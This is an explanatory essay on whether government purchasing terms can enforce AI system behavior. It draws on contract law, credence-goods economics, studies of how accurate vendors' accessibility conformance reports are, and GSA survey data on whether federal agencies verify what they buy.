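# Can purchasing rules enforce how AI systems behave?

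## What does it mean to enforce behavior through a purchase?

Procurement is the process by which an organization, here usually a government, specifies, buys and accepts goods and services. Governments also use it to make rules, since a company that wants a contract has to accept its conditions. The sums are large enough that many companies want one. The US government awards more than $760 billion in contracts a year, according to *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Schoemaker adds that suppliers often extend the practices they adopt for government work to their commercial customers.

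Public buyers now write conditions of this kind for artificial intelligence. The General Services Administration (GSA), the US agency that runs government-wide purchasing contracts, set October 19, 2026 as the effective date for its AI contract language, as Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*. Conditions on AI often concern behavior, such as how accurate a model is or what happens to the data people type into it. A condition enforces behavior if it makes the vendor's product behave better. It can also produce only a signed statement that the product behaves well, and the two results may look the same in the contract file.

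### One purchase, from requirement to remedy

Suppose a federal benefits agency wants an assistant that answers the public's questions about eligibility. The assistant runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that learns from large datasets and answers prompts in natural language. Federal agencies must buy commercial products when these meet their needs, so the purchase falls under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal buying. Part 12 currently exists in two versions, the codified text and a shorter rewrite that appears in the Department of Energy's *Part 12* (2026) as a deviation from the codified rule. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* lists Part 12 among the parts for which the regulation's drafters have proposed new text.

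The agency has the most freedom at the start, when it writes the requirement. It can ask for anything that it can describe and that some vendor will sell. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget, calls for "clear and specific requirements". Requiring an assistant to answer at least 970 of 1,000 specified eligibility questions correctly would qualify, but requiring only that it "be accurate" hardly would.

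The agency then publishes a solicitation, or request for offers. Under the rewritten text, for purchases of up to $9 million, the agency asks for quotations and sends a purchase order to the supplier it picks. The contract forms when the supplier accepts in writing or does a substantial part of the work. Above that sum, the agency normally asks for full proposals. In both cases it has to announce how it will choose. A contracting officer, the official with authority to sign, can add clauses beyond the standard list only with a formal deviation or an instruction in the agency's own rules. Individual buyers therefore have much of their discretion in how they describe the product.

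Some of the evidence that vendors supply will be attestations, which are formal statements that their own products or practices meet a requirement. The longest-studied attestations are accessibility reports, in which vendors describe how well their products work for people with disabilities. An AI vendor may also supply a system card, the developer's own report on a model's training, tests, risks and safeguards. The agency can reject an offer that lacks the information it requested, but its requests are limited. Under the Department of Energy text, agencies generally must not require sellers of commercial software to provide technical information that they do not customarily give the public. A vendor that keeps its training records private therefore has a good argument for withholding them from the agency.

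When evaluating offers, the agency does not have to consider anything beyond technical merit, price and past performance. The contracting officer has broad discretion over how to evaluate quotations, so the agency could put its 1,000 questions to every candidate and reject those that fail, but Part 12 does not require it to do so.

The award fixes the terms. The standard clause for these purchases, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2026), makes the vendor's representations and certifications part of the contract and ranks the contract's documents in case they conflict. The vendor's software license ranks fourth if the parties attach it as an addendum, and the specification ranks ninth and last. If the agency writes its accuracy threshold only into the specification, and the license disclaims any promise about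 accuracy, the license would seem to take precedence.

At acceptance, the agency takes delivery and becomes liable to pay. The vendor may tender only items that conform to the contract, and the government may inspect or test them and refuse any that do not. But under the codified rule, the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Acceptance* (2026), the government by default relies on the contractor's assurances, an approach meant for simple products. For complex products or critical uses, the contracting officer must write other inspection procedures into the contract. An assistant that tells people whether they qualify for benefits seems to be a candidate for such procedures. The rewritten Part 12 has no separate section on acceptance, and under it agencies rely on the contractor to do all the inspection and testing needed to ensure that a commercial service conforms before presenting it.

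Monitoring covers the months or years of use that follow. Under the standard clause, the agency must exercise its rights within a reasonable time after it discovered a defect, or should have discovered it, and before any substantial change in the item's condition. The second limit suits a truck better than software. If the vendor replaces the underlying model in May, a defect from March may no longer exist in the product. An agency that wants logs, repeat tests or notice of model changes is better off asking for them in the original contract, because later changes to the terms need the vendor's written agreement.

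The remedies run from mild to severe. The agency can require the vendor to repair or replace the product, or perform the service again, at no extra charge. If that fails, it can seek a lower price. It can also terminate the contract for cause if the vendor breaks a term or, when asked, fails to give adequate assurance that it will perform in future. The agency normally sends a cure notice first, which warns the vendor and gives it a chance to fix the problem. A termination for cause goes into a government database of contractors' records. The vendor can appeal, and if the termination was improper, the law treats it as one for the government's convenience, so the agency must pay for the work done so far plus reasonable charges. Unless an express warranty provides otherwise, the vendor does not owe consequential damages for defects in accepted items, so if false answers lead people to miss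 benefits, the agency probably cannot pass the resulting losses on to the vendor.

### What the buyer asks for, and whose evidence it takes

The benefits agency could require the vendor to provide a document, such as a system card; to follow a process, such as testing for false answers before each update; or to achieve an outcome, such as no more than 3 percent of answers being false. A vendor can provide an excellent document about a poor model, or run every test faithfully and still ship a model that does badly on them. Only the outcome requirement specifies how the model must behave, but it is also the hardest to check, whereas anyone can see whether a document has arrived.

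The evidence can come from the vendor's attestation, the buyer's own test, or an audit by a third party. Verification means checking an attestation against evidence that the vendor does not control. The US Department of Defense has graded evidence of its suppliers' cybersecurity in a similar way. According to Schoemaker, a supplier's self-assessment earns low confidence, a departmental review of its security plans combined with an interview earns medium, and on-site validation earns high. The departmental review is only partly independent, because the supplier wrote the plans. Better evidence costs more. Schoemaker cites a draft Defense Department rule that estimates annual costs of about $14,300 for a company that assesses itself and $37,000 for one that undergoes assessment and certification.

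An agency can combine any of these requirements with any of these sources. For example, it can set a strict outcome requirement but take the vendor's word that the product meets it.

### Three properties of an assistant

A behavioral property is a fact about what a system does in use, such as how often it answers factual questions falsely. That rate is the average of its error rates on each kind of question, weighted by how often people ask that kind. If an assistant answers 1 percent of simple questions and 20 percent of hard ones falsely, its overall rate will be 2.9 percent at an agency whose callers ask hard questions a tenth of the time and 10.5 percent at one whose callers ask them half the time. A rate in a contract therefore means little unless the contract also specifies the mix of questions.

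The rate of disclosing personal data is the share of conversations in which the assistant reveals information about a person to someone with no right to it. This rate depends on who is asking, because someone trying to extract other people's records may succeed often even if ordinary callers almost never trigger a disclosure. A definition of the rate therefore has to specify the type of user.

The last example is a promise that the vendor will never train a model on the buyer's data. This stretches the term "behavior" a little, because it governs the vendor rather than the assistant, but buyers write it into the same contracts. An agency can measure the rates of false answers and disclosures from the assistant's outputs if it has enough transcripts and a record of the right answers and of who may see what. But the outputs don't show whether the vendor trained on the agency's data. Two vendors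 could run identical copies of one model for a year and produce the same transcripts word for word, even if one deleted the agency's conversations each night and the other saved them to train its next model.

### When the buyer cannot judge quality

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, analyzed this difficulty for used cars, where the seller knows whether a car is bad (a "lemon") and the buyer does not. In his example, quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But buyers cannot tell the cars apart, so all cars must have the same price. If that price is 1, only owners of cars with a quality of 1 or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so no buyer will pay 1. Lowering the price does not help, because owners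 of the better remaining cars then refuse to sell too. At any price *p* up to 2, the average quality is *p*/2 and the average car is worth three quarters of *p* to a buyer, so nobody trades. Akerlof puts the loss at half a unit of value per car.

Akerlof chose cars as his example for clarity, not realism, and AI products plainly do sell, so the milder version of his argument applies better to them. If agencies cannot tell a careful vendor from a careless one, vendors have an incentive to test less, because a careful vendor pays the whole cost of its extra testing while most of the benefit goes to the reputation of AI products in general.

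Akerlof also listed institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. Public contracts contain rough equivalents. The right to a repair or a lower price works like a guarantee, and evaluating vendors on past performance works like a brand name, since a vendor that disappoints can lose the next sale. Both depend on the buyer eventually finding out that the product was bad, as the owner of a used car generally does.

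Buyers of some goods never learn whether they got what they needed. Economists already distinguished search goods, which a buyer can judge by inspection, from experience goods, which a buyer can judge after use. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of the first and wine as an example of the second. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality is expensive to judge even after purchase. Their typical case is a repair, where the car runs again but the owner cannot tell whether it needed the new part. According to Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, the 1973 paper argued that sellers in a competitive market will persistently prescribe more than the customer needs, because the expert who diagnoses the fault also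 sells the repair.

How bad this gets depends on what the customer can check. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a survey of the field, begins with the old advice to have the mechanic put the replaced part in the trunk, which at least proves that a part was replaced. In its model, prices alone can keep sellers honest if customers are alike, if going to a second expert after the diagnosis costs too much, and if either the customer can verify what the seller did or the result is verifiable and the seller is liable for an inadequate one. In Chiu and Karni's model, by contrast, customers differ in patience and in the cost of seeking a second opinion, and no equilibrium is free of fraud even though customers refuse to pay for a repair that does not work.

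Unlike the car owner, the benefits agency knows what it wants, so it worries only about paying for something it did not get. With respect to false answers, the assistant is an experience good if the agency checks its transcripts and close to a credence good if it never does. The promise not to train on the agency's data is a credence good either way. The vendor has no equivalent of the old part that a mechanic leaves in the trunk, and liability does not help much when a broken promise produces no visible result.

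### Four conditions for enforcement

For a contract term to change what a vendor does, the contract has to define the required property so that both sides can agree on what counts as a breach. Someone also has to be able to measure that property, breaches have to be likely to be discovered, and the buyer has to use the remedy when one is found.

A weakness in one condition is hard to make up for elsewhere. Suppose a vendor saves $200,000 by skipping the work that would keep false answers under 3 percent, and would lose $1 million if the agency terminated the contract. If the agency has a one in five chance of noticing a violation, and acts on half of those it notices, the vendor's expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × $1 million, or $100,000, so skipping the work is profitable. Doubling the penalty would only bring the vendor to break-even, and if the agency never looks, no penalty is large enough.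 Real vendors are not this calculating, and many would do the work anyway, out of pride or for the sake of other customers, but then the contract term has not enforced the behavior.

"The assistant must be accurate" fails the first condition. The 3 percent limit, with its fixed list of questions, meets the first two. Enforcement then depends on whether the agency reruns the questions after the vendor changes the model, and on what it does about a bad result. "The vendor will not train on our data" is a very clear contract term, but an agency that sees only the assistant's answers cannot measure compliance with it.

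## How accurate are vendors' accessibility reports?

Accessibility should be one of the easier properties to enforce through purchasing. A published standard lists the criteria, and anyone who can open the product can test many of them. Vendors have also described their products on a common form for years, so researchers can compare those descriptions with the products.

### How the report works

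*Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, as amended*, requires US federal agencies, rather than their vendors, to ensure that people with disabilities can use the technology the agencies buy, build or run, unless this would impose an undue burden. The U.S. Access Board's *Revised 508 Standards and 255 Guidelines* set the technical requirements. For web pages and most software, they adopt the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), a list of testable criteria from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web. WCAG has three levels, A, AA and AAA. Federal agencies must meet the 38 criteria at levels A and AA of version 2.0, which dates from 2008. One criterion requires a text alternative for every meaningful image, which a screen reader, a program that reads the screen aloud, can read to blind users.

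An agency is responsible for the accessibility of products it did not make, so it asks vendors to report on their products' accessibility. The usual form is the *Voluntary Product Accessibility Template® (VPAT®)* (2025) from the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association of technology companies. Any vendor can use the form without joining the council. The completed form is called an accessibility conformance report (ACR), although older studies call it a VPAT too. The vendor fills it in or pays a consultant to, and is responsible for the contents either way. A cover page gives the product's version, the date and the evaluation methods, and then each criterion has a row with a rating and space for remarks.

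GSA's *Understanding Vendor Claims in Accessibility Conformance Reports for Section 508 Conformance* explains the ratings to federal buyers, but its explanations differ slightly from the template's definitions.

| Rating | Definition in the template | GSA's explanation to buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Supports | At least one way of using the product meets the criterion "without known defects", or an alternative gives equivalent access | The product fully conforms and is generally a safe choice |
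| Partially supports | Some functions fail the criterion | The product does not conform, and the buyer should find out where |
| Does not support | Most functions fail the criterion | The product does not conform, and the buyer should be cautious |
| Not applicable | The criterion is irrelevant to the product | The buyer should find out why |

The template's definition of "supports" rules out only known defects, so a vendor that has never tested its product could give every row that rating without departing from the definition. A buyer who followed GSA's explanation would then conclude that the product fully conforms. GSA's instructions to vendors, *How to Create an Accessibility Conformance Report*, do require them to test first. But the same instructions make remarks optional on rows rated "supports", where a buyer most needs to know what the vendor did. The template allows a fifth rating,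 "not evaluated", only for AAA criteria, so a vendor that has not tested has no approved way to say so on the rows that federal buyers care about.

The rating "Partially supports" can describe a product with one faulty button or one in which nearly half the functions fail, and a buyer can tell which only from the remarks.

### Checking one row

Suppose the benefits agency's assistant displays its answers on a white background in a mid-grey that web designers write as #777777. The relevant criterion requires ordinary text to have a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 with its background. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* defines the ratio as

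(*L*₁ + 0.05) / (*L*₂ + 0.05),

where *L*₁ is the relative luminance of the lighter color and *L*₂ that of the darker, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. White has a luminance of 1 and this grey about 0.1845, so the ratio is 1.05 / 0.2345, or about 4.48. The text fails. The next darker grey, #767676, comes out at about 4.54 and passes.

The contrast threshold of 4.5 to 1 comes from multiplying an older minimum by an allowance for vision loss. Older standards set the minimum at 3 to 1 for people with normal vision, and people with 20/40 vision, which is common at around age 80, lose contrast sensitivity by a factor of roughly 1.5.

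If the vendor has rated this row "supports", a single failing text color is enough to refute the claim. A buyer can check a color in about a minute by reading its code in a web browser and typing it into a free calculator. The buyer also has to rule out exceptions, since large text needs a contrast of only 3 to 1, and logos, decoration and inactive buttons have no minimum. Confirming the claim takes much longer because the buyer has to check every text color. Text often changes color when a user points at it or selects it, and each of these states has to pass separately, according to *Contrast and Color Accessibility*, a guide from WebAIM, an organization that trains web developers.

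Even the result for colour contrast has not always been clear-cut. MacDonald's *WCAG reaches consensus on threshold colours* compared how eight checking tools treated #777777 text on white, which has a contrast ratio of 4.48, just below the minimum of 4.5. Five tools rounded the ratio up and passed the text, and three failed it. The working group behind WCAG agreed only in October 2016 that rounding was not allowed. Before then, a vendor could have relied on a pass from a respected tool and honestly reported "supports" for text that failed.

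### What researchers found when they checked

*Assessing the Accuracy of Vendor-Supplied Accessibility Documentation* (DeLancey, 2015) appears to be the first systematic comparison of vendors' reports with their products. DeLancey, a librarian at Western Kentucky University, collected reports from 17 vendors of databases, journal platforms and similar products. She then ran an automated scanner on each product's main page, a page of search results and a full-text article. The reports followed the older Section 508 standard, which had 16 checkpoints for websites, for 272 answers in total. The scanner could test 189 of these. DeLancey counted an answer as wrong if the scanner found a problem where the vendor had claimed full compliance or marked the checkpoint "not applicable". She checked each problem by hand to exclude the scanner's mistakes.

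Vendors claimed full compliance on 64 percent of the checkpoints they considered applicable and partial compliance on another 24 percent. Of the 189 answers that the scanner could test, 37 (19.6 percent) were wrong. Discrepancies appeared in 16 of the 17 reports.

Three checkpoints accounted for at least 28 of the 37 errors. Nine vendors claimed that all their images had text alternatives, and six were wrong. Twelve claimed fully accessible forms, but at most one of the 17 platforms had forms without faults, so at least 11 of those claims were wrong. Fifteen claimed either that all their frames (sections of a page that load separate content) had titles or that the checkpoint did not apply to them. The scanner found untitled frames on 13 platforms, so at least 11 of those 15 answers were wrong. On the other checkpoints that the scanner could test, fewer than 7 percent of the answers conflicted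 with the scanner's results.

DeLancey's figure probably understates the problem. She left 83 answers unchecked, and three pages are a small part of a large database. The 189 answers also include those in which the vendor admitted a fault. These could not count as errors, so the error rate among favorable claims must be higher than 19.6 percent. On the other hand, the count treats every defect alike. An unlabeled search box is much worse than most of the untitled frames, which held advertisements or social media sharing buttons that a blind student can do without.

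For *Filling the Gap in Database Usability*, Willis and O'Reilly (2020) trained a graduate student to test all 351 databases at Wichita State University's libraries with a keyboard and a screen reader instead of a scanner, checking at least three items in each. This catches faults that scanners tend to miss. For example, many sites have a link that lets keyboard users skip the menus. A scanner can detect this link, but the student found that on search pages it often led to the filters in the margin instead of the results.

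Vendors had supplied reports for 227 of the databases. Willis and O'Reilly sorted these by how well the report agreed with the student's findings:

- 10 databases (4 percent) matched on every criterion.
- 138 (61 percent) were "partial matches", which differed on one criterion.
- 79 (35 percent) were "not a match", which meant two or more failures.

*Voluntary Product Accessibility Templates* (Tucker, Rall and Ireton, 2026) gives the share of full matches in this study as 10 percent, but 10 is the number of databases that fully matched their reports. The correct share is 4 percent. Although that share is low, nearly two thirds of the databases differed from their reports on at most one criterion.

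The 227 databases also amount to fewer than 227 separate tests of vendors' accuracy. The libraries had reports from only about 29 vendors and none from the other 48 (62 percent). A large vendor usually puts dozens of databases on a single platform, so one fault there is counted dozens of times. This seems to have happened with the skip link, which was missing or faulty in 159 of the 227 databases and which Willis and O'Reilly name as the main source of disagreement.

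A 4 percent match rate is consistent with DeLancey's finding that about 80 percent of answers passed her scan, because most answers can be right while almost every report contains a mistake. Her scanner could test about 11 rows per report. If each row had an 80 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 11 were right would be 0.8¹¹, or about 9 percent. In her scan, one report in 17 passed on every row tested. The calculation is only a rough illustration, since real errors are not independent and a careless vendor is likely to be careless throughout.

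Both studies took more labor than most buyers can spare. Zavala and Reidsma (2020) describe a faster method in *Trust, But Verify*. They read 65 detailed accessibility reviews published by a group of universities and found the same five faults in nearly every product: badly structured headings, missing text alternatives, badly labeled forms, low contrast and trouble with keyboard navigation. Their method checks only these. The tester opens a typical page, runs a free browser extension that flags the first four, and then presses the Tab key repeatedly to see whether a keyboard user can reach every element and move away from it again. This takes three to five minutes per product.

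Zavala and Reidsma compared seven vendors' reports with the products themselves at their library at Grand Valley State University, choosing vendors whose contracts were expensive or up for renewal. Every product had problems that were missing from its report. The publisher Taylor & Francis had claimed to meet every guideline, but its platform had the most faults of the seven, including a loop near the bottom of the page that keyboard users could not leave. Recent reports from ProQuest and EBSCO, two large database companies, admitted several problems and generally described them correctly. Zavala and Reidsma conclude that a report full of "supports" is a warning sign, and that a detailed "partially supports" is a reason for some trust. This is a sensible rule of thumb more than a measured relationship, because they tested only seven vendors and about a page from each. Their test also produced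 no error rate to compare with DeLancey's.

Tucker and colleagues interviewed four librarians whose work includes accessibility checks, and report a perception that vendors' reports are useful but work more as marketing than as rigorous documentation. One librarian, with more than a decade of experience, had seen accuracy improve but still would not take a report at face value. With only four interviews and no product testing, the study cannot establish how accurate the reports are. Tucker and colleagues also examined 15 current reports for authorship, date and tools. Vendors had posted 13 of the 15 on their websites, whereas only one of the 17 vendors in DeLancey's study had done so, and another took nine months to send her a report.

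### How far the numbers reach

All of these comparisons involve products that academic libraries buy. The samples are small or dominated by a few vendors, and the libraries chose them for convenience. DeLancey's reports predate the current federal standard, which took effect in January 2018, and some of Willis and O'Reilly's databases changed during testing. The measurements are also old, and no larger or more recent study comparing reports with the products themselves seems to exist. Tucker and colleagues leave that comparison to future research. *We scored 28 published ACRs on documentation quality alone* (LoPresti, 2026) reviews earlier work and cites only one error rate, DeLancey's, which was by then 11 years old.

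We therefore can't assume that the 19.6 percent or the 4 percent applies to payroll software or an AI assistant. Reports on those products could be more accurate, because richer vendors can afford specialists, or less accurate, because fewer people have checked them. Two research teams and one quick audit each found undisclosed faults in nearly every product they checked, and that pattern seems more likely to carry over because they used different methods on different products in different years.

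### Where the errors come from

Some vendors do little testing before they fill in the form. The template requires them to describe their evaluation methods but sets no minimum. The Washington Post's *Accessibility Conformance Report International Edition* (2026) lists a combination of automated, manual and functional testing. In NV Access' *Accessibility Conformance Report International Edition* (2024), the whole entry is "Vendor product knowledge". NV Access presumably knows more about accessibility than most companies, since it makes NVDA, the screen reader that Willis and O'Reilly's student used. A thin entry does not prove that a report is wrong, but it gives the buyer nothing to check. Such entries are fairly common, according to WebAIM's *Making VPATs and ACRs More Effective in Procurement*.

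LoPresti, whose firm sells accessibility services to both buyers and vendors, read 28 accessibility reports collected by a Houston college library but did not test the products. Ten described their methods in 14 words or fewer, and two cited little or nothing beyond general product knowledge. Only three gave both the name and version of a screen reader or similar tool, details another tester would need to repeat the work.

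Even a vendor that tests its product cannot test everything. If it examines 20 of 2,000 screens, it can miss a fault that a customer finds on the first day. The results also depend on the tool. *Accessibility Metatesting* (2023), a comparison of nine automated tools, draws on earlier research showing that even tools meant to be comprehensive differ substantially in the problems they report. A vendor and a buyer using different tools can therefore both test in good faith and find different problems.

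Vendors may also leave part of the product out. Several of DeLancey's vendors argued that they could not answer for other publishers' material, even on their own platforms. Twelve of the 17 did not address PDFs because no checkpoint clearly covered them, although many of the platforms delivered articles in that format. A similar gap is appearing with AI products. *A Protocol for Evaluating the Accessibility of AI-Generated Educational Materials* (2026) lists vendors' accessibility claims for several AI tools. Google's report on its text-to-speech service covers the web page where customers operate the service, whereas the video company HeyGen makes explicit claims about the captions and transcripts its tools produce. If the benefits agency received a report on its assistant, it would have to ask whether the ratings covered only the chat window or also the tables and links in the model's answers.

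An online product may change every few weeks, so a report that was accurate when the vendor signed it can become wrong. Seven of LoPresti's 28 reports were more than two years old, and the oldest dated from April 2019. Willis and O'Reilly suspected that outdated reports explained many of the mismatches they found. An old report can still be right about a product's faults, though. Oxford University Press finalized its report in 2017, and when Zavala and Reidsma tested the platform more than two years later, they found all the faults the publisher had disclosed.

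Other errors come from the criteria and the people who interpret them. Contrast can be measured, but someone has to judge whether a text alternative describes its image well. Zavala and Reidsma found many images on the publisher Wiley's platform with the word "image" as their alternative text. A scanner that only checks whether text is present would pass them. One vendor in DeLancey's study claimed to offer a way to skip repeated menus because users could bookmark its pages, which is irrelevant. Several others highlighted search terms with color alone but claimed to comply with the rule against relying on color, arguing that the highlighting was only for emphasis. In five of the reports LoPresti examined, the vendor rated at least one row "supports" but described a defect in the remarks beside it. One of these vendors conceded that some labels "may be incorrectly applied or missing".

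The vendor's interest in the sale underlies all of these. In the checklist *How I Evaluate an ACR (VPAT®)*, the accessibility consultant Roselli advises buyers to be very wary when the vendor wrote the report itself. Vendors usually do write their own reports. Among the reports in Tucker and colleagues' sample that identified an evaluator, seven relied on the vendor's own staff alone. Like LoPresti, Roselli works in a trade that earns money from independent evaluations, but the concern is reasonable.

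The incentive can distort reports even when vendors are honest. Since "supports" means that the vendor knows of no defects, a vendor that tests thoroughly will find faults and have to report them, while one that barely tests can return a cleaner form. If the buyer simply counts the "supports" ratings, the careful vendor loses. This resembles the used-car problem Akerlof described, except that here the careful seller can look worse than the careless one.

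None of these causes requires dishonesty. A report is dishonest only if the vendor knew that a statement was false or misleading when it made it, and the studies cannot settle that because they only compare reports with products. There are some hints that ignorance and carelessness explain a good part of the errors. A few vendors in DeLancey's study made themselves look worse than they were by admitting noncompliance with a rule that did not apply to them. The vendors in LoPresti's contradictory rows plainly knew about the defects, but they disclosed them in the next column, so they were probably not trying to deceive anyone. Another vendor in DeLancey's study had marked a checkpoint "not applicable" when it did apply, but it apologized when she pointed this out and promised to correct both the report and the product. It is harder to excuse the vendor that forbade her to scan its platform,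 although nothing in the license agreement prevented it.

An inaccurate report causes a buyer much the same problem whether the vendor lied or was mistaken. A blind applicant who cannot submit a form is no better off because the vendor sincerely believed the form worked. The difference matters more when choosing a remedy, because the threat of punishment for lying does little to improve reports from vendors that have not checked their products.

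### What an inaccurate report is still good for

When no product on the market fully conforms, the federal standard requires an agency to buy the one that best meets the standard while also serving the agency's business needs. This situation is probably common, since Zavala and Reidsma had never come across a vendor site that met every guideline. The agency then has to compare imperfect products, and vendors' reports are a reasonable place to start because they go through the same criteria in the same order.

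A vendor's admissions of failure are also more believable than its claims of success, because they can lose the vendor a sale. DeLancey's vendors acknowledged partial or complete failure on more than a third of the checkpoints they considered applicable. Almost half of the vendors with video or audio admitted that it was not accessible at all. Her scanner could not have found this, because the pages it scanned contained no video or audio. A university with many deaf students would want to know about such a failure before signing a contract.

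WebAIM advises buyers to request the report at the start, then ask what has changed in the product since the report's date, who tested it, with which tools, and when the vendor will fix the listed faults. It also suggests scoring each row for the quality of the explanation as well as the rating, with a zero for an uninformative answer. This would partly fix the incentive problem, because a vendor with a detailed "partially supports" could then score better than one with a bare "supports". Scoring well takes some knowledge of accessibility, but much less time than testing the product.

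It is harder to tell whether requiring a report makes products more accessible. In Willis and O'Reilly's tests, databases with a report scored 74 percent on average, and those without one scored 67 percent. The difference is modest, and databases with reports did clearly worse on downloadable files and data tables. Large vendors are more likely to have both a report and a team of accessibility specialists, so the reports may not be the cause of the higher average.

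In some cases, a report and a complaint together led to a repair. One librarian interviewed by Tucker and colleagues compared a vendor's new report with faults that outside testers had published earlier, and found that the product had improved. Oxford's platform shows that a report alone may not lead to repairs. Its report listed missing text alternatives, ambiguous form labels and pages that keyboard users could not fully operate, and Zavala and Reidsma's test of a single page confirmed this. Libraries had access to an accurate description of these faults for more than two years, but the faults remained. Zavala and Reidsma planned to raise them when the contract came up for renewal.

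## Do government buyers check what they require?

A buyer that doubts a vendor's accessibility report can test the product before paying for it. In its annual Section 508 survey, GSA asks federal agencies how often they verify what vendors deliver. GSA published the latest results, the *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report*, in March 2026. Sixty agencies and 152 of their component bureaus responded, but 43 other agencies did not, including the Office of Personnel Management.

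GSA converted the answers into scores from 0 to 5. Agencies averaged 3.44 for their purchasing practices, which GSA classes as high. They averaged 1.96 for how fully the technology they had tested met the accessibility standard, which GSA classes as low.

### Asking and checking

The purchasing score combines six questions about how often an agency takes a particular step. The figures below are percentages of the 60 agencies.

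| Step | Almost always | Often | Sometimes | Rarely or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers accessibility in market research | 38 | 18 | 17 | 20 |
| Puts all applicable requirements in solicitations | 48 | 8 | 22 | 15 |
| Considers accessibility when evaluating offers | 42 | 8 | 18 | 25 |
| Puts compliance or performance clauses in contracts | 38 | 13 | 13 | 28 |
| Raises defects with the vendor | 45 | 8 | 20 | 20 |
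| Verifies what the vendor delivers | 30 | 13 | 23 | 27 |

"Almost always" means at least 90 percent of the time, and "sometimes" means 11 to 50 percent. The missing 7 percent are four agencies that buy no technology.

Twenty-nine agencies almost always ask for accessibility, but only 18 almost always check that they got it, and half of all agencies check no more than half the time. The difference is nearly the same among the 110 component bureaus that do their own buying, where 47 percent almost always ask and 29 percent almost always check. These bureaus belong to only ten parent agencies, so they add little independent evidence.

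Checking may be slowly becoming more common. In GSA's *Governmentwide Findings* for fiscal 2024, 58 of 245 respondents (23.7 percent) almost always verified deliverables, up from 16 percent a year earlier. The fiscal 2025 figure was 30 percent, but this may not reflect a further increase in checking, because GSA changed both the answer options and the mix of respondents.

The agencies reported all of these figures themselves, and GSA used no outside data to validate them, according to its *Appendix A*, which sets out the survey's methods. GSA had earlier developed a plan to spot-check agencies' websites and documents, but made its scope depend on the resources available in fiscal 2025. Agencies probably verify accessibility less often than they report. Readers can check an official's claim about how often the agency asks for accessibility against its published solicitations, but they have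 no similar record to show that a reported test was never run.

Agencies ask for more than they check because asking is easier. GSA offers a free tool that supplies the accessibility language for a solicitation, but testing a product takes time and expertise. In 35 of the 60 agencies, the Section 508 manager works on it part time, averaging about nine hours a week, and eight agencies have no such manager. Only a fifth of the agencies require their purchasing staff to take accessibility training designed for their role.

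### Does better purchasing produce more accessible technology?

GSA found that agencies' purchasing scores "do not correlate meaningfully" with their conformance scores. It concluded that good purchasing does not ensure accessible technology unless agencies also validate and follow up. The scores are too indirect to show that accessibility terms in contracts have no effect.

The purchasing score mostly measures what agencies ask of vendors, because only one of its six equally weighted questions is about verification. An agency that never verified anything but almost always took the other five steps would score 4.17, which GSA would class as very high. GSA also gave full marks for "not applicable" answers, so the four agencies that buy no technology raised the average. Without them, the average would be about 3.33.

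The conformance score mostly covers material that agencies publish themselves. It averages nine measures, and seven of these are for web pages, documents and videos, so an agency could buy excellent software and still score badly because of its PDFs. Purchased products appear mainly in the other two, hardware and software, and agencies had tested only about 4 percent of their hardware and 5 percent of their software.

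Missing results distort the conformance score further. Half of the agencies did not track test results for their software, so they got a zero for software regardless of how accessible it was. GSA also notes that agencies that test a broad range of technology tend to report lower conformance than those that test a narrow range. A diligent agency can therefore look worse than a lax one, much as a vendor that tests thoroughly gets fewer "supports" ratings.

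Sixty agencies is also a small sample. In a group that size, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.2 (1 is a perfect match), so a weak but real relationship would be hard to detect. GSA does not report the correlation it found. And agencies buy many of the same products. If one department presses a vendor into repairing its chat software, every other customer gets the repair too, including agencies that never asked for it. A comparison between agencies would miss this effect even if it were large.

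Scores for testing and repair did show a moderate positive correlation with conformance, which fits the idea that checking for accessibility helps more than requiring it. But agencies that lacked the resources to test could receive a conformance score of zero, so the scoring method would produce some correlation by itself. GSA also reports that its overall implementation score, which averages policy, purchasing and testing, rises with conformance, and treats this as support for building accessibility into purchasing. Since purchasing scores alone show no such relationship, policy and testing presumably account for most of it.

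The fiscal 2024 survey contains more direct evidence about purchased products, because GSA asked respondents to estimate how well several widely used types of software conformed. Among those who gave an estimate, 44 percent rated their chat system fully conformant (80 of 181). The share was 22 percent for learning management systems (34 of 156) and 15 percent for the portals where employees complete performance reviews (17 of 117). GSA's percentages are lower because it divides by all 245 respondents, including those without the product and the 50 or more per product that did not know. Many products came close to full conformance, and another 69 respondents put their chat system at 90 to 99 percent. These are estimates rather than test results, and agencies may have built some of the systems themselves. Still, GSA concluded that much commercial technology does not fully conform and that agencies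 frequently buy it anyway.

### Legal ways to buy a product that fails

Agencies can often lawfully buy a product that does not fully conform to the Section 508 accessibility standards. GSA's *Understanding Section 508 Exceptions* describes several exceptions, three of which an agency must justify in writing. An agency can claim an "undue burden" if conformance would cause significant difficulty or expense, given the resources available to the program. It can claim a "fundamental alteration" if conformance would change the nature of the product, for example when staff need a small portable device and the only conforming one is bulky. The "best meets" exception lets an agency buy the closest match when no commercial product fully conforms, but it does not apply to custom software.

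Suppose the benefits agency finds three assistants on the market, none of which works properly with a screen reader. To use the "best meets" exception, the agency has to record what market research it did, which criteria the products fail and why its choice is the best available. It also has to give people who cannot use the assistant another way to get the same information, such as a staffed telephone line. If the contract accepts the assistant with its known faults, those faults are not a breach, and the vendor has no duty to fix them unless the agency has negotiated a repair schedule.

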